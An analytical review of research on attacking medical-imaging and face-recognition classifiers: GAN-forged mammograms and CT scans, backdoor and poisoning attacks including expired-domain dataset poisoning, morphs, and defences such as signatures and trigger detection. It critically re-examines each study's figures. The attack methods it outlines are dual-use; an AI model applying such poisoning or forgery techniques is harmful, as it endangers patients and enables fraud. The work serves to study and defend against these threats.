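Zhou and colleagues wanted to alter mammograms in ways that would deceive both the software and the radiologist. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened in Pittsburgh between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and the other 918 had remained free of it for at least a year. The researchers trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the patients, used 10 per cent to adjust it and tested it on the rest.

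They then built two image generators, one to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and one to remove it from diseased ones. Both came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images, a second classifies images as real or generated, and training them against each other improves both. The generators redrew the 438 test images so that every cancer case looked healthy and every healthy case looked cancerous.

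The classifier separated cancerous from healthy images better on the forgeries than on the genuine test images. Its AUC was 0.94 on the forgeries, labelled by what the forgers wanted them to show, and 0.82 on the genuine images. One possible reason is that the generators drew tumours with the features a network learns to detect, while real tumours are often less typical.

Before tampering, the classifier detected 44 of the 74 real cancers at a threshold of 0.5, and the forged removals hid 42 of those 44. It had also correctly cleared 319 healthy images, and the forged insertions turned 209 of them into false alarms. In total, 251 of 363 forgeries (69 per cent) worked. Removals probably succeeded more often than insertions partly because the classifier already tended to label images healthy and had missed 30 real cancers. Zhou and colleagues also made the forgeries at a lower resolution and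 concluded, from a lower AUC of 0.79, that sharper forgeries are more likely to fool the software. Their counts do not support this, since 240 of 346 low-resolution forgeries worked, also 69 per cent.

Five breast radiologists then tried to tell genuine images from forged ones. They first looked at 100 mammograms they knew were genuine, to get used to the reduced resolution, and then at another 100 without being told these were genuine too. Three of the five accepted no more than 60 per cent of the second set as genuine, so suspicion alone was enough to make them doubt real mammograms.

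In the main test, they judged 436 images, about half of them forged. They then studied 100 genuine mammograms, each shown beside its forged version and an image of the difference between the two, with no further explanation, and judged 440 new images. The table gives the percentage of images they judged correctly before and after this training.

| Years in breast imaging | Forgeries spotted, before | Forgeries spotted, after | Genuine images accepted, before | Genuine images accepted, after |
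|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 13 | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 12 | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 7 | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| Under 1 | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |

Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved after the training, from 67 to 75 per cent overall accuracy. The one with 13 years' experience spotted more forgeries afterwards only because she had become more willing to call any image a forgery, and her overall accuracy went from 58 to 57 per cent. Zhou and colleagues are therefore generous in concluding that the training helped the more experienced readers with little or no downside. Neither long experience nor long reading times were associated with better results.

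Even the best reader would raise mostly false alarms in a clinic, where almost every image is genuine. She wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the genuine mammograms. If one image in a set of 10,000 were forged, she would have a 71 per cent chance of catching it and would wrongly reject about 600 genuine ones.

The experiment shows that forgeries could mislead the classifier and pass as genuine mammograms. Nobody asked the radiologists for a diagnosis, so it does not show how many women they would have misdiagnosed. In ordinary practice they would also have had sharper images, the patient's notes and often her earlier mammograms, any of which might expose a fake tumour.

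### Lung nodules added to CT scans and removed from them

In an earlier experiment, *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) did ask for diagnoses. They altered nodules in lung CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices that form a three-dimensional picture. Nodules are small round growths that may be cancer if they are large enough. The program cut a small cube out of the scan, blanked its centre and used a generator to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One generator was trained on large nodules, so it filled the gap with a large nodule. Another was trained on tissue with only tiny, harmless ones. The program then added noise to match the rest of the scan and put the cube back. The process was automatic, which matters because a radiologist may read a scan minutes after it is made.

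The researchers hired three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and gave them 80 complete scans to diagnose without mentioning any tampering. Thirty scans had one to four added nodules, and 30 had all their nodules removed. The other 20 were untouched, half with cancer and half without. On the untouched scans, the radiologists found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and cleared every healthy patient.

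Radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules. They thought a third of these patients needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and the rest needed follow-up. Mirsky and colleagues report that removing nodules succeeded 94 per cent of the time, but their patient-by-patient counts show success in 81 of 90 readings, or 90 per cent. They also write that tampering always fooled the lung-cancer software they tested, which had won a million-dollar competition in 2017, but their counts show that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose nodules had been removed. By either set of figures the attack worked very well, and it required no knowledge of the software because the forged scans looked like scans of other patients.

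The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. They still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the scans with added nodules and 87 per cent of those with removed ones. Each of the three radiologists read only five scans of each kind, so the 60 per cent represents nine wrong readings out of 15. Removals probably stayed hard to detect because they leave nothing to inspect, whereas radiologists can examine an added nodule. One radiologist also noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added nodules.

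To test whether the generator was needed, Mirsky and colleagues had a program paste pictures of real nodules into healthy scans. They then asked one radiologist, the same one who had spotted the telltale pattern earlier, to separate ten of these scans from ten with genuine cancers. He caught all ten forgeries, from cut airways and mismatched noise, but wrongly labelled three genuine scans as fake. The paper contrasts this with CT-GAN's near-perfect record, but that record comes from radiologists who did not suspect tampering. The fairer comparison is with radiologists who had been warned, whom CT-GAN's added nodules fooled 60 per cent of the time. The generator clearly helps, but by less than the paper suggests.

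Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could gain access to the scans. With a hospital's permission, they entered at night while the cleaners had the doors open, and took 30 seconds to attach a small computer to the cable leading from a CT scanner. The device intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital's network carried unencrypted, and the passwords of more than 27 staff members. The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its customers did not encrypt this traffic either. Hospitals may have improved their security since this test in 2019. The study covered most of the steps of a real attack, but it tested the deception of radiologists and the hospital break-in separately, and no patient's care depended on either test.

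### Who would bother

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, found a motive for attacks in American medical billing. Doctors and hospitals want insurers to pay as much as possible, while insurers want to pay as little as possible. Doctors already adjust what they submit. Some practise upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Others adjust their claims legally. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised members treating obese patients to list the diseases that make up metabolic syndrome instead of billing for the syndrome itself, because insurers tended to refuse claims that combined it with obesity.

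Insurers were using machine learning to check claims, and some had begun to ask for images as proof. The article describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist would first submit pictures of other people's melanomas. Once the insurer started checking that the picture belonged to the patient, the dermatologist would make faint changes to the patient's own picture instead. The dermatologist could do this only for borderline moles, where experts disagree, so that a human reviewer would have trouble proving fraud.

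An obvious objection is that someone who can alter stored images could commit simpler frauds, such as sending a different image or billing for an operation that never happened. To illustrate how well established ordinary fraud is, Chang and colleagues cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over $1.6 billion in losses.

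Finlayson and colleagues anticipated part of this reply in 2018. They wrote that X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could catch a substituted image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones or with everything other patients had submitted. A faint change to the patient's own image would leave those distinctive features intact. This argument applies only where the insurer runs such checks, and it doesn't cover bills for operations that never took place.

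Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, added that many doctors would be reluctant to submit another patient's picture but would feel comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several. That seems right, and rotation can be enough to change a classifier's output. But doctors who would not submit another patient's picture would presumably also refuse to add calculated noise, which Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues themselves describe as overt fraud. The billing motive is therefore a convincing explanation for rotating or selecting images, but much less so for making the invisible changes that most laboratory work studies.

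Finlayson conceded that attacks on imaging systems were hypothetical at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. His example of an insurer's mole classifier also assumes that the fraud deceives a program. Forged anatomy suits frauds that have to deceive a person. Mirsky and colleagues describe a man who takes out disability insurance, stages an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to his own scan, which doesn't require the insurer to use a classifier. They also suggest a blackmailer who alters a few scans in an archive and demands money to reveal which ones.

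None of these works documents a real attack in which someone altered a patient's image to deceive a classifier or a doctor. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that sophisticated attacks of this kind had yet to be found in health care, and the review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* called the risk "somewhat theoretical at present". The real crimes that Chang and colleagues cite in their account of possible attackers are ransomware and billing fraud. These works give no support to claims that altered-image attacks are common. But the lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful forgery would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis and few people would think to investigate it as a crime.

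### Training against attacks, and detecting them

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against faint changes. Developers attack their own classifier while training it and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Dong and colleagues write the aim as choosing parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the classifier and L is its loss, as before. The inner part is the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the harm that change does.

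In the linear example, such training would favour smaller weights. An X-ray that starts with a score of 1.5 would stay positive only if the absolute weights added up to less than about 191, instead of 251. Smaller weights also make the classifier respond less to real signs of disease, so this X-ray would keep its score of 1.5 only if the remaining weights were better placed. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues warned of a material loss of accuracy from the general defences of their day, but Dong and colleagues say that adversarial training generally preserves performance on unaltered images. A hospital would have to measure the effect on its own classifier, because every extra missed cancer among ordinary patients is a certain harm, while the attack may never happen.

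Adversarial training cannot help against forged anatomy. A classifier that reports cancer in a scan with an added nodule has classified the altered image correctly, and training it to ignore convincing nodules would make it miss real ones.

Another defense is to clean every image before classifying it, for example by smoothing away fine detail. Dong and colleagues point out that the decisive part of a medical image may be only a few pixels wide, so cleaning can remove signs of disease along with the attack.

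Detectors, programs that try to recognise altered images, could in principle catch both faint changes and forgeries, but methods designed for ordinary photographs do not always work on medical images. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that looks for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise. Without adaptation, it failed on their forged CT scans because a CT scanner computes its slices from many measurements, which changes the noise. A detector is also a classifier, so an adaptive attacker can look for a change that alters the diagnosis without setting off the detector.

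In *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026) tested such an informed attacker, which they say earlier studies of defences for medical images had not considered. Their attacker got past five advanced defences and fooled the classifier they protected. This does not prove that every defence of this type will fail, and clinicians would rarely know which one their hospital used. But the result makes earlier reports of success much less reassuring.

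### Digital signatures

Levy and colleagues recommend protecting the files instead, by hardening the hospital's systems and digitally signing the images. The scanner computes a hash, a short number that in practice changes whenever any part of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's viewer and the classifier each compute the hash again and use a matching public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered even one pixel in between, so it detects both faint changes and ones as large as a whole tumour. Knowing how the check works doesn't help an attacker who lacks the secret key.

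Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed a related scheme in which the hospital stores a hash of each image when it is captured, so that investigators can later compare it with the image the classifier received. The hashes need secure storage, whereas a signature travels with the file. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supported signatures in 2019, and some suppliers offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive that used them. Old scanners and viewers may not support them. Compressing a file for legitimate reasons also breaks the signature, so somebody has to sign the new version, and the compression software becomes another target.

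A signature protects an image only from the moment of signing. In Mirsky and colleagues' hospital test, it would have exposed changes made to a scan as it travelled over the cable, if the scanner or its workstation had signed the scan before sending it. It would not expose fraud by a clinic that controls the camera. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an eye doctor who sticks a computed patch on the lens, so that every patient appears to need treatment even though no file has been altered. A signature also would not reveal that a dermatologist had tilted the camera or photographed someone else's mole.

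Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to such controls for another reason. He argues that doctors often alter the data they enter because an automated system has made a bad decision and they have no other way to get a patient treated. Where nobody knows the true answer, such a workaround looks the same as an attack. Checks on tampering would stop both, and would strengthen insurers, who have their own reasons to manipulate the outcome. Finlayson and colleagues had described an insurer that adds noise to retinal photographs to avoid paying for surgery, but signatures would catch that too. Slee's objection is stronger for billing codes than for images, because several billing descriptions of a patient may be equally true. A doctor who alters a scan to get a treatment approved leaves false evidence in the patient's record, and the next doctor may act on it.

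## Poisoned training photographs in face recognition

A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a picture since the camera signed it, but it does not help when someone has tampered with the photographs the network learned from. Developers of face recognition train on hundreds of thousands of photographs or more, too many to examine each one closely.

### How a network learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants the software to recognise anyone in a certain pair of green sunglasses as John. He takes photographs of many different people, adds the sunglasses to each, labels them all "John" and slips them into the training data. Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the total error as small as possible:

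min over θ of [ sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over ordinary photographs + sum of L(f_θ(x with sunglasses), John) over poisoned ones ]

The poisoned photographs have nothing in common except the sunglasses, so the easiest way to reduce the model's error on them is to treat the sunglasses as strong evidence for John. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stays about the same, because almost nobody in them wears that exact pair. Chen and others demonstrated such an attack in 2017. According to *FoggySight* (2020), a proposal for hiding from face search services, they also made it work with a real pair of glasses.

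Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, built backdoored networks to test a way of finding their triggers. They started with pictures of 1,595 people from YouTube videos and dropped everyone with fewer than 100 pictures, which left 599,967 pictures of 1,283 people. They set aside ten pictures of each person for testing. For each attack, they added 500 poisoned pictures, each with the trigger faintly blended in, to the remaining pictures. They trained 50 networks this way, each with a different hat, mask, bow tie, fake moustache or pair of sunglasses as its trigger.

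The backdoored networks correctly named 98.34 per cent of ordinary test faces on average, compared with 97.86 per cent for an untouched network, so a buyer who tested them only on ordinary faces would have had a slight reason to prefer a backdoored one. When the trigger was present, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's chosen name 99.19 per cent of the time, and the least successful attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time.

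The 500 pictures made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data, but they were all labelled with one person's name. The average person had about 458 training pictures, so adding 500 pictures of other people would have more than doubled the size of a typical target's folder, and anyone who opened it would probably notice.

Raj and colleagues also trained ten networks to respond only to two accessories worn together, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. The networks gave the attacker's chosen name 99.95 per cent of the time when both accessories were present and 1.2 per cent when one was missing, so a stranger wearing only the hat would rarely trigger the backdoor. But 20 of the 32 pictures in every training step had to contain one or both accessories, so the attacker would need to control the training.

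The researchers added these accessories with software rather than photographing people wearing them, though they cite work by Wenger and others that used physical objects as triggers. A bigger difference from street surveillance is that these networks chose among 1,283 fixed names, while a surveillance system compares face templates. If the trigger pulls every wearer's template towards John's, a wanted man in the sunglasses would no longer match his custody photograph. He would escape detection unless the watchlist included John, in which case he would set off an alert for John. This seems likely given how these networks work, but Raj and colleagues did not test it.

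### Recovering the trigger

The search for a trigger begins with a suspected target, t. A program looks for a single change, v, that makes the network answer t when added to any ordinary face:

min over v of the average of [ L(f(x + v), t) + λ₁·TV(v) + λ₂·‖v‖₁ ]

TV(v) penalises ragged patterns, ‖v‖₁ penalises changes to many pixels, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these penalties. The result is a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. The program then compares the smudge with pictures of 50 accessories to find where each fits best, pastes each accessory there on test faces, and ranks the accessories by how often the network classifies the faces as t.

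The program put an accessory of the right type and colour among its first five suggestions for 74 per cent of the 50 networks. A brute-force search, which tried every accessory in many positions and sizes, did so for 56 per cent. When Raj and colleagues added 101 other objects to the collection, the figures fell to 68 and 38 per cent. The accessories in the collection differed from the attacker's but were of the same five types, which made the search easier than it might be in practice.

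A buyer would not know whether a network had a backdoor, so Raj and colleagues ran the search for every name in ten clean and ten backdoored networks. They flagged a network if some accessory fooled it more than 80 per cent of the time. The method caught 94 per cent of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. They interpret these false alarms as accidental backdoors. A network that identifies most wearers of a certain hat as one particular person is indeed defective, whatever the cause. But because the method flags so many clean networks, a flag is very weak evidence that a supplier tampered with the network.

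### Poisoning the check for masks and photographs

Many systems at doors and on phones check whether a face is live before they try to recognise it. An impostor who holds up a photograph of an enrolled person gets in with probability

P(passes the liveness check) × P(matches, given that it passed)

Printed portraits already have a high chance of matching, as Cao and colleagues showed, so the liveness check is almost the only barrier. A backdoor in the matcher lets people pass as the one person the attacker chose before training, whereas a backdoor in the liveness check could let the attacker pass as anyone whose photograph he can print. A better matcher would make this second attack more reliable.

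In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) attacked two liveness detectors, STDN and PatchNet. They chose one picture of a face on a screen as the trigger and hid its features in pictures of live faces from the training data. The changes were barely visible and the label "live" was still correct, so a person checking the data would see little wrong. The detectors learned to associate the hidden features with live faces. The table shows the results as percentages, with the average error being the mean of the rates of accepting spoofs and rejecting live faces.

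| Detector and test collection | Poisoning rate | Average error before | Average error after | Trigger accepted as live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW | 50 | 12.7 | 19.1 | 100 |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 100 |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 43 |

Iwamatsu and colleagues write that the average error barely changed in the STDN test, but by their own figures it rose by half, which a careful buyer would notice. Both PatchNet attacks were well hidden. All the attacks needed poisoning rates of 50 per cent or more, far beyond what an outsider could add unnoticed to a large collection. The trigger was also one particular picture, and the researchers did not test one that would work whichever face was on the print.

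The danger is greatest at unattended doors and passport gates, where an attacker wants to be matched to someone else. A wanted man passing a face recognition camera on a London street wants to avoid a match, so a weak liveness check is of little use to him.

### Scraped photographs and expired domains

To poison a network, an outsider must get pictures into its training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses, which still have their original labels in the list.

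"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines several image collections, three of which contain faces, mostly of celebrities. These collections are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures it used to host. The paper reports a 2022 check of the domains and estimates how many pictures an attacker could control for $1,000.

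| Collection | Pictures | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |

These shares amount to roughly 190, 610 and 4,400 pictures. All three exceed the share that Raj and colleagues poisoned, but the comparison overstates the attacker's power, because Raj and colleagues' 500 pictures all carried one person's name, while a buyer of old domains has to accept whatever names the list attaches to those addresses. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many of the pictures belong to any one person, and they did not train a face recognition network on poisoned data.

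The researchers tested the effect on a general model that links pictures with text. In their own copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, they replaced 1,000 pictures and left the captions unchanged. In 60 per cent of attempts, the trained model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted. Poisoning can therefore work even when the attacker cannot change the labels, though how well this would work on a face network remains untested.

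To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains for each and logged requests for a year. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the pictures they controlled. A developer who had downloaded a collection before an attacker bought the domains would be safe.

A developer can also detect swapped pictures by checking each one against a published hash. FaceScrub and PubFig supply hashes, but nearly all the download tools don't check them, and VGG Face has none. However, checking hashes also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or recompressed.

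Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this attack, but they searched only LAION-400M and another collection of captioned pictures, not the three face collections. They also do not show that any police supplier trains on the face collections, so the threat to surveillance is only a possibility.

### Models from a supplier

A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor without buying old domains. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, point out that training takes so much computing power that many developers rent it from cloud companies, which gives someone else an opportunity to plant a backdoor. Insiders at hospitals and face recognition companies have a similar opportunity. Backdoors that need two accessories and attacks on liveness checks are most realistic when the attacker runs the training, because the attacker can then poison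 half the data or doctor most of the pictures in every step.

Wahida and colleagues propose a defence in which five commercial vision-language models examine each training picture for suspicious marks and vote on whether it is poisoned. They report 100 per cent accuracy, but they told the models to look for stickers, make-up, hats and glasses, and tested the vote on only 100 pictures from each of three collections, one of which shows objects instead of faces. The test was too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, the method would flag nearly 6,000 clean pictures in Raj and colleagues' data, along with the 500 poisoned ones.

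This defence also requires the training pictures, which a buyer of a finished model may never see. If the supplier gives access to the network's parameters, the buyer can still search it for triggers, but would have to deal with the false alarms that Raj and colleagues found.

### Two people on one enrolled photograph

Tampering with an enrolled photograph can let two people use one identity document. The usual method is a morph, a single picture that blends two faces. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guide to handling morphs, Ngan and Grother (2025) describe how one person applies for a passport with the morph and receives a genuine document. The other can then travel on it, because the picture looks enough like them to pass checks by both a border guard and face recognition software.

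Templates show why one picture can match two people. Let a and b be the two people's templates, scaled to length 1, and suppose that the morph's template m lies halfway between them. If a and b are unrelated, so that a · b is about 0, then a + b has length √2. A live picture x of the first person scores

s(x, m) = (x · a + x · b) / √2 ≈ s(x, a) / √2

The man who scored 0.62 against his own photograph would score 0.44 against the morph, still above the threshold of 0.40. His accomplice would also score 0.44 if he too scored 0.62 against his own photograph. People who look alike would score higher, because x · b would be above zero. Real software blends pixels, not templates, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

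More accurate recognition has not solved the problem, perhaps because a network that raises the man's ordinary score to 0.80 also raises his score against the morph, to 0.57. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a 2026 workshop at which Ngan presented results for five leading developers. Over seven years, their software had come to miss far fewer genuine matches, but its vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all.

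Morph detectors have improved more. In 2020, Ngan, Grother and colleagues found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that detectors working from a single photograph generally missed more than 88 per cent of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. According to NIST, the best single-photograph detectors now catch up to 100 per cent at that rate, but only if they have trained on examples from the software that made the morph. With unfamiliar software, detection can fall well below 40 per cent. Differential detectors compare the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at a passport gate. The best catch 72 to 90 per cent of morphs across different kinds of morphing software, but a passport office handling a first application usually has no second photograph to compare.

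If morphs are rare, most alarms will be false, as with police alerts on the street. If ten of 100,000 travellers carried morphed passports, a detector that catches 72 per cent of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would find about seven and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the threshold according to the risk of fraud and the number of cases their staff can investigate. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing test of detectors, compares them at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. Ngan has also suggested running detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

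Ngan and Grother recommend that when a detector flags a passport application, staff look for flaws around the eyes, nostrils and lips and check the file for traces of editing software. Staff should also compare the photograph with the applicant's earlier ones. A morph typically gives a high score in this comparison, but lower than usual. Ageing or a poor picture can also lower the score. The agency can then reject the photograph and require a new one taken under supervision.

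Taking photographs under supervision from the start is the best defence, because the applicant then cannot submit a morph. Police watchlists already have much of this protection, since nearly all their pictures are custody photographs. Morphs are therefore mainly a problem for passports. Ngan and Grother cite several detected cases, including activists who got a photomontage into a passport in 2018, but nobody knows how common morphs are.

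### Poisoning one's own photographs

Some people want to poison face recognition to protect themselves. Two programs, Fawkes and LowKey, slightly alter a person's photographs before she posts them online. If a company scrapes the altered pictures and trains its system on them, the system should fail to recognise her in later, unaltered pictures. This protection can work well in the laboratory. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a related method that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and cut a trained network's accuracy on the protected people to 8 per cent.

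Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested the photo-altering programs Fawkes and LowKey and concluded that they give a false sense of security. Once a company has scraped a picture, the person in it cannot change its protection, but the company can keep the picture until a better network is available. The company can also alter its own photographs with the same program and train a network to recognise people despite the changes. To keep protecting the person, the picture would have to fool every future network. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads at the time, so many people may have published photographs believing they were safe.

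Later privacy tools have also often been tested under unrealistic conditions. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that tests since 2022 typically gave the network the whole photograph or a rough crop, whereas a real system first aligns and crops the face. When they added these steps, a standard method's success rate fell from 54.8 to 24.3 per cent, while that of their own earlier method fell from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent. On three newer networks that neither method had been designed against, the standard method lost 90 to 98 per cent of its protection when these steps were added, and their own method lost 20 to 69 per cent.

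These results don't show that protection is impossible. Parlayıcı and colleagues gained 24 to 58 percentage points by accounting for the alignment step when they computed the changes, as LowKey had already done. They tested whether already trained networks matched altered pictures to unaltered ones, not what happens when a company trains on the altered pictures. Their work is therefore evidence that photographs can be protected against some current systems, but it doesn't answer Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' objection about future ones.

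*AuraMask* (2026) describes photo filters that take one to three seconds to apply, compared with minutes in some cases for older methods, but its tests used existing networks such as ArcFace and FaceNet. The evidence favours Radiya-Dixit and colleagues for anyone who needs to stay unrecognised for years. Altered photographs may still delay a company that rarely updates its software. They offer no protection against a watchlist of custody photographs, because the police take those pictures.

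## Poisoned training images in hospitals

When a hospital retrains a classifier on its own images, its staff can tamper with the training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an insider with access to the image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned chest X-rays to a million others. After the next round of training, a pneumonia classifier misses the disease more often in one demographic group. The errors resemble known health disparities, so an investigation may start late or not at all.

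The scenario is hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues attacked no system and cite no case in which it happened. They rate their confidence in it as medium, meaning that comparable studies in related fields support it. They reserve "high" for scenarios that studies relevant to health care directly support.

### Where the figure of 100 to 500 comes from

The scenario depends on the claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model however large its training set is. Abtahi and colleagues cite five works for this number. Three are about language models, and the other two, *BadNets* and *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, are early papers on backdoors in neural networks, including image classifiers. Abtahi and colleagues repeat in the introduction that the size of the dataset makes no difference, citing only one of the five, a 2025 paper on language models.

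Abtahi and colleagues give little evidence for their claims about image classifiers. They write that an attack needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the network is trained on 10,000 images or a million, and they cite *BadNets*. But *BadNets* tested attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs and made no such comparison. For vision transformers, their table of evidence cites the *Trojaning* paper from 2018, two years before researchers introduced vision transformers. The table also cites ten works in a supplement, without linking them to particular figures.

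Abtahi and colleagues offer a reason why the number might stay constant. Developers usually pass the data through the network several times, so in three to five passes the network processes 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean ones there are. This is correct, but it doesn't account for whether the clean images contradict the poisoned ones.

Suppose the network cannot distinguish k poisoned X-rays with the label "healthy" from n X-rays with the correct label "pneumonia", so it gives all of them the same probability p of pneumonia. Its loss on these images is

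−n log p − k log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = n / (n + k). If the poisoned X-rays carry a trigger, such as a white square, no clean image looks like them. Then n is zero and the best p is zero, whether the rest of the dataset holds ten thousand images or a million. If they carry no trigger and merely show patients from one group, n counts every correctly labelled pneumonia in that group. With 10,000 of those and 250 poisoned images, p is still 0.98.

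The calculation is greatly simplified. Real X-rays vary, so a network would misclassify borderline cases earlier, and it may fail to learn a trigger that appears too rarely. But the calculation shows why a roughly constant number is plausible for a backdoor and implausible for a fault that affects a whole demographic group.

Abtahi and colleagues call the fault in their scenario a backdoor, yet it harms patients according to their demographic group. If the backdoor needs a trigger, someone has to add it to those patients' later X-rays, but the insider in their threat model cannot interfere with the classifier once it is in use. A radiographer could place a small marker beside the patients she chose, but then she could harm only the people she X-rayed herself.

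### False labels for one group of patients

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran the experiment closest to the scenario. They used 26,684 chest X-rays and targeted one group at a time, defined by sex, age or both. In the training data, they changed between 5 and 100 per cent of that group's pneumonia labels to "no finding" without altering the images. They then tested the networks trained on this data on X-rays with correct labels.

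The networks missed more pneumonias in the targeted group, but their overall performance barely changed. Patients aged up to 20 were the most vulnerable age group. The classifier had originally missed fewer pneumonias in them than in patients overall. It became worse than average for them only when somewhere between 50 and 75 per cent of their pneumonias were falsely labelled.

About 1,070 of the 18,500 X-rays in the training data were of these young patients, so an insider would not have needed many false labels. A million X-rays with the same mix of ages would include about 58,000 from this group. If one in five showed pneumonia, half of the positive labels would be 5,800, over twenty times the number in the scenario. The effect in this experiment depended on the share of the group's labels that the attacker changed, which is the opposite of what Abtahi and colleagues claim.

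The attack also affected patients it did not target. False labels for patients aged 60 to 80 worsened the network's performance on those aged 40 to 60, presumably because their X-rays look similar. A network trained to miss pneumonia in women also did worse on women than on men in two collections of images from other hospitals.

### Backdoors in X-ray and tissue classifiers

Backdoors with a trigger are much easier to plant. *Explainability Matters* (2020) by Nwadike and others, an early demonstration on chest X-rays, used a public collection of 112,120 images and put a trigger on 40 per cent of the training images. The attack worked almost perfectly on X-rays with the trigger. On clean X-rays the network had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.846 for a network trained without the trigger. But an insider could hardly alter 40 per cent of a hospital's archive without anyone noticing.

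A later experiment, in Tamang's *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), needed only about 47 poisoned images, fewer than the minimum of 100 that Abtahi and colleagues give. Tamang put a small white square on 1 per cent of 4,708 training X-rays and changed their labels. However, the X-rays measured only 28 by 28 pixels, so the square covered a much larger part of the picture than it would in a hospital image.

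*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) attacks four medical foundation models that match images with text. Users can adapt such a model to a new task with a few labelled images. They train only a prompt, which is a short list of numbers added to the text side, and leave the rest of the model fixed. The researchers used 32 images per label, poisoned 5 per cent of them, and trained the prompt together with a trigger made of faint noise and a small patch. The table gives percentages from both works.

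| Experiment | Share poisoned | Clean accuracy, untouched | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamang, chest X-rays | 1 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 98.9 |
| Tamang, chest X-rays | 10 | 86.6 | 75.6 | 100 |
| Khan and colleagues, COVID-19 X-rays (MedCLIP) | 5 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 99.6 |
| Khan and colleagues, mixed chest X-rays (MedCLIP) | 5 | 58.5 | 47.2 | 99.1 |
| Khan and colleagues, bowel tissue (PLIP) | 5 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 98.2 |
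| Khan and colleagues, digestive tissue (QuiltNet) | 5 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 82.0 |

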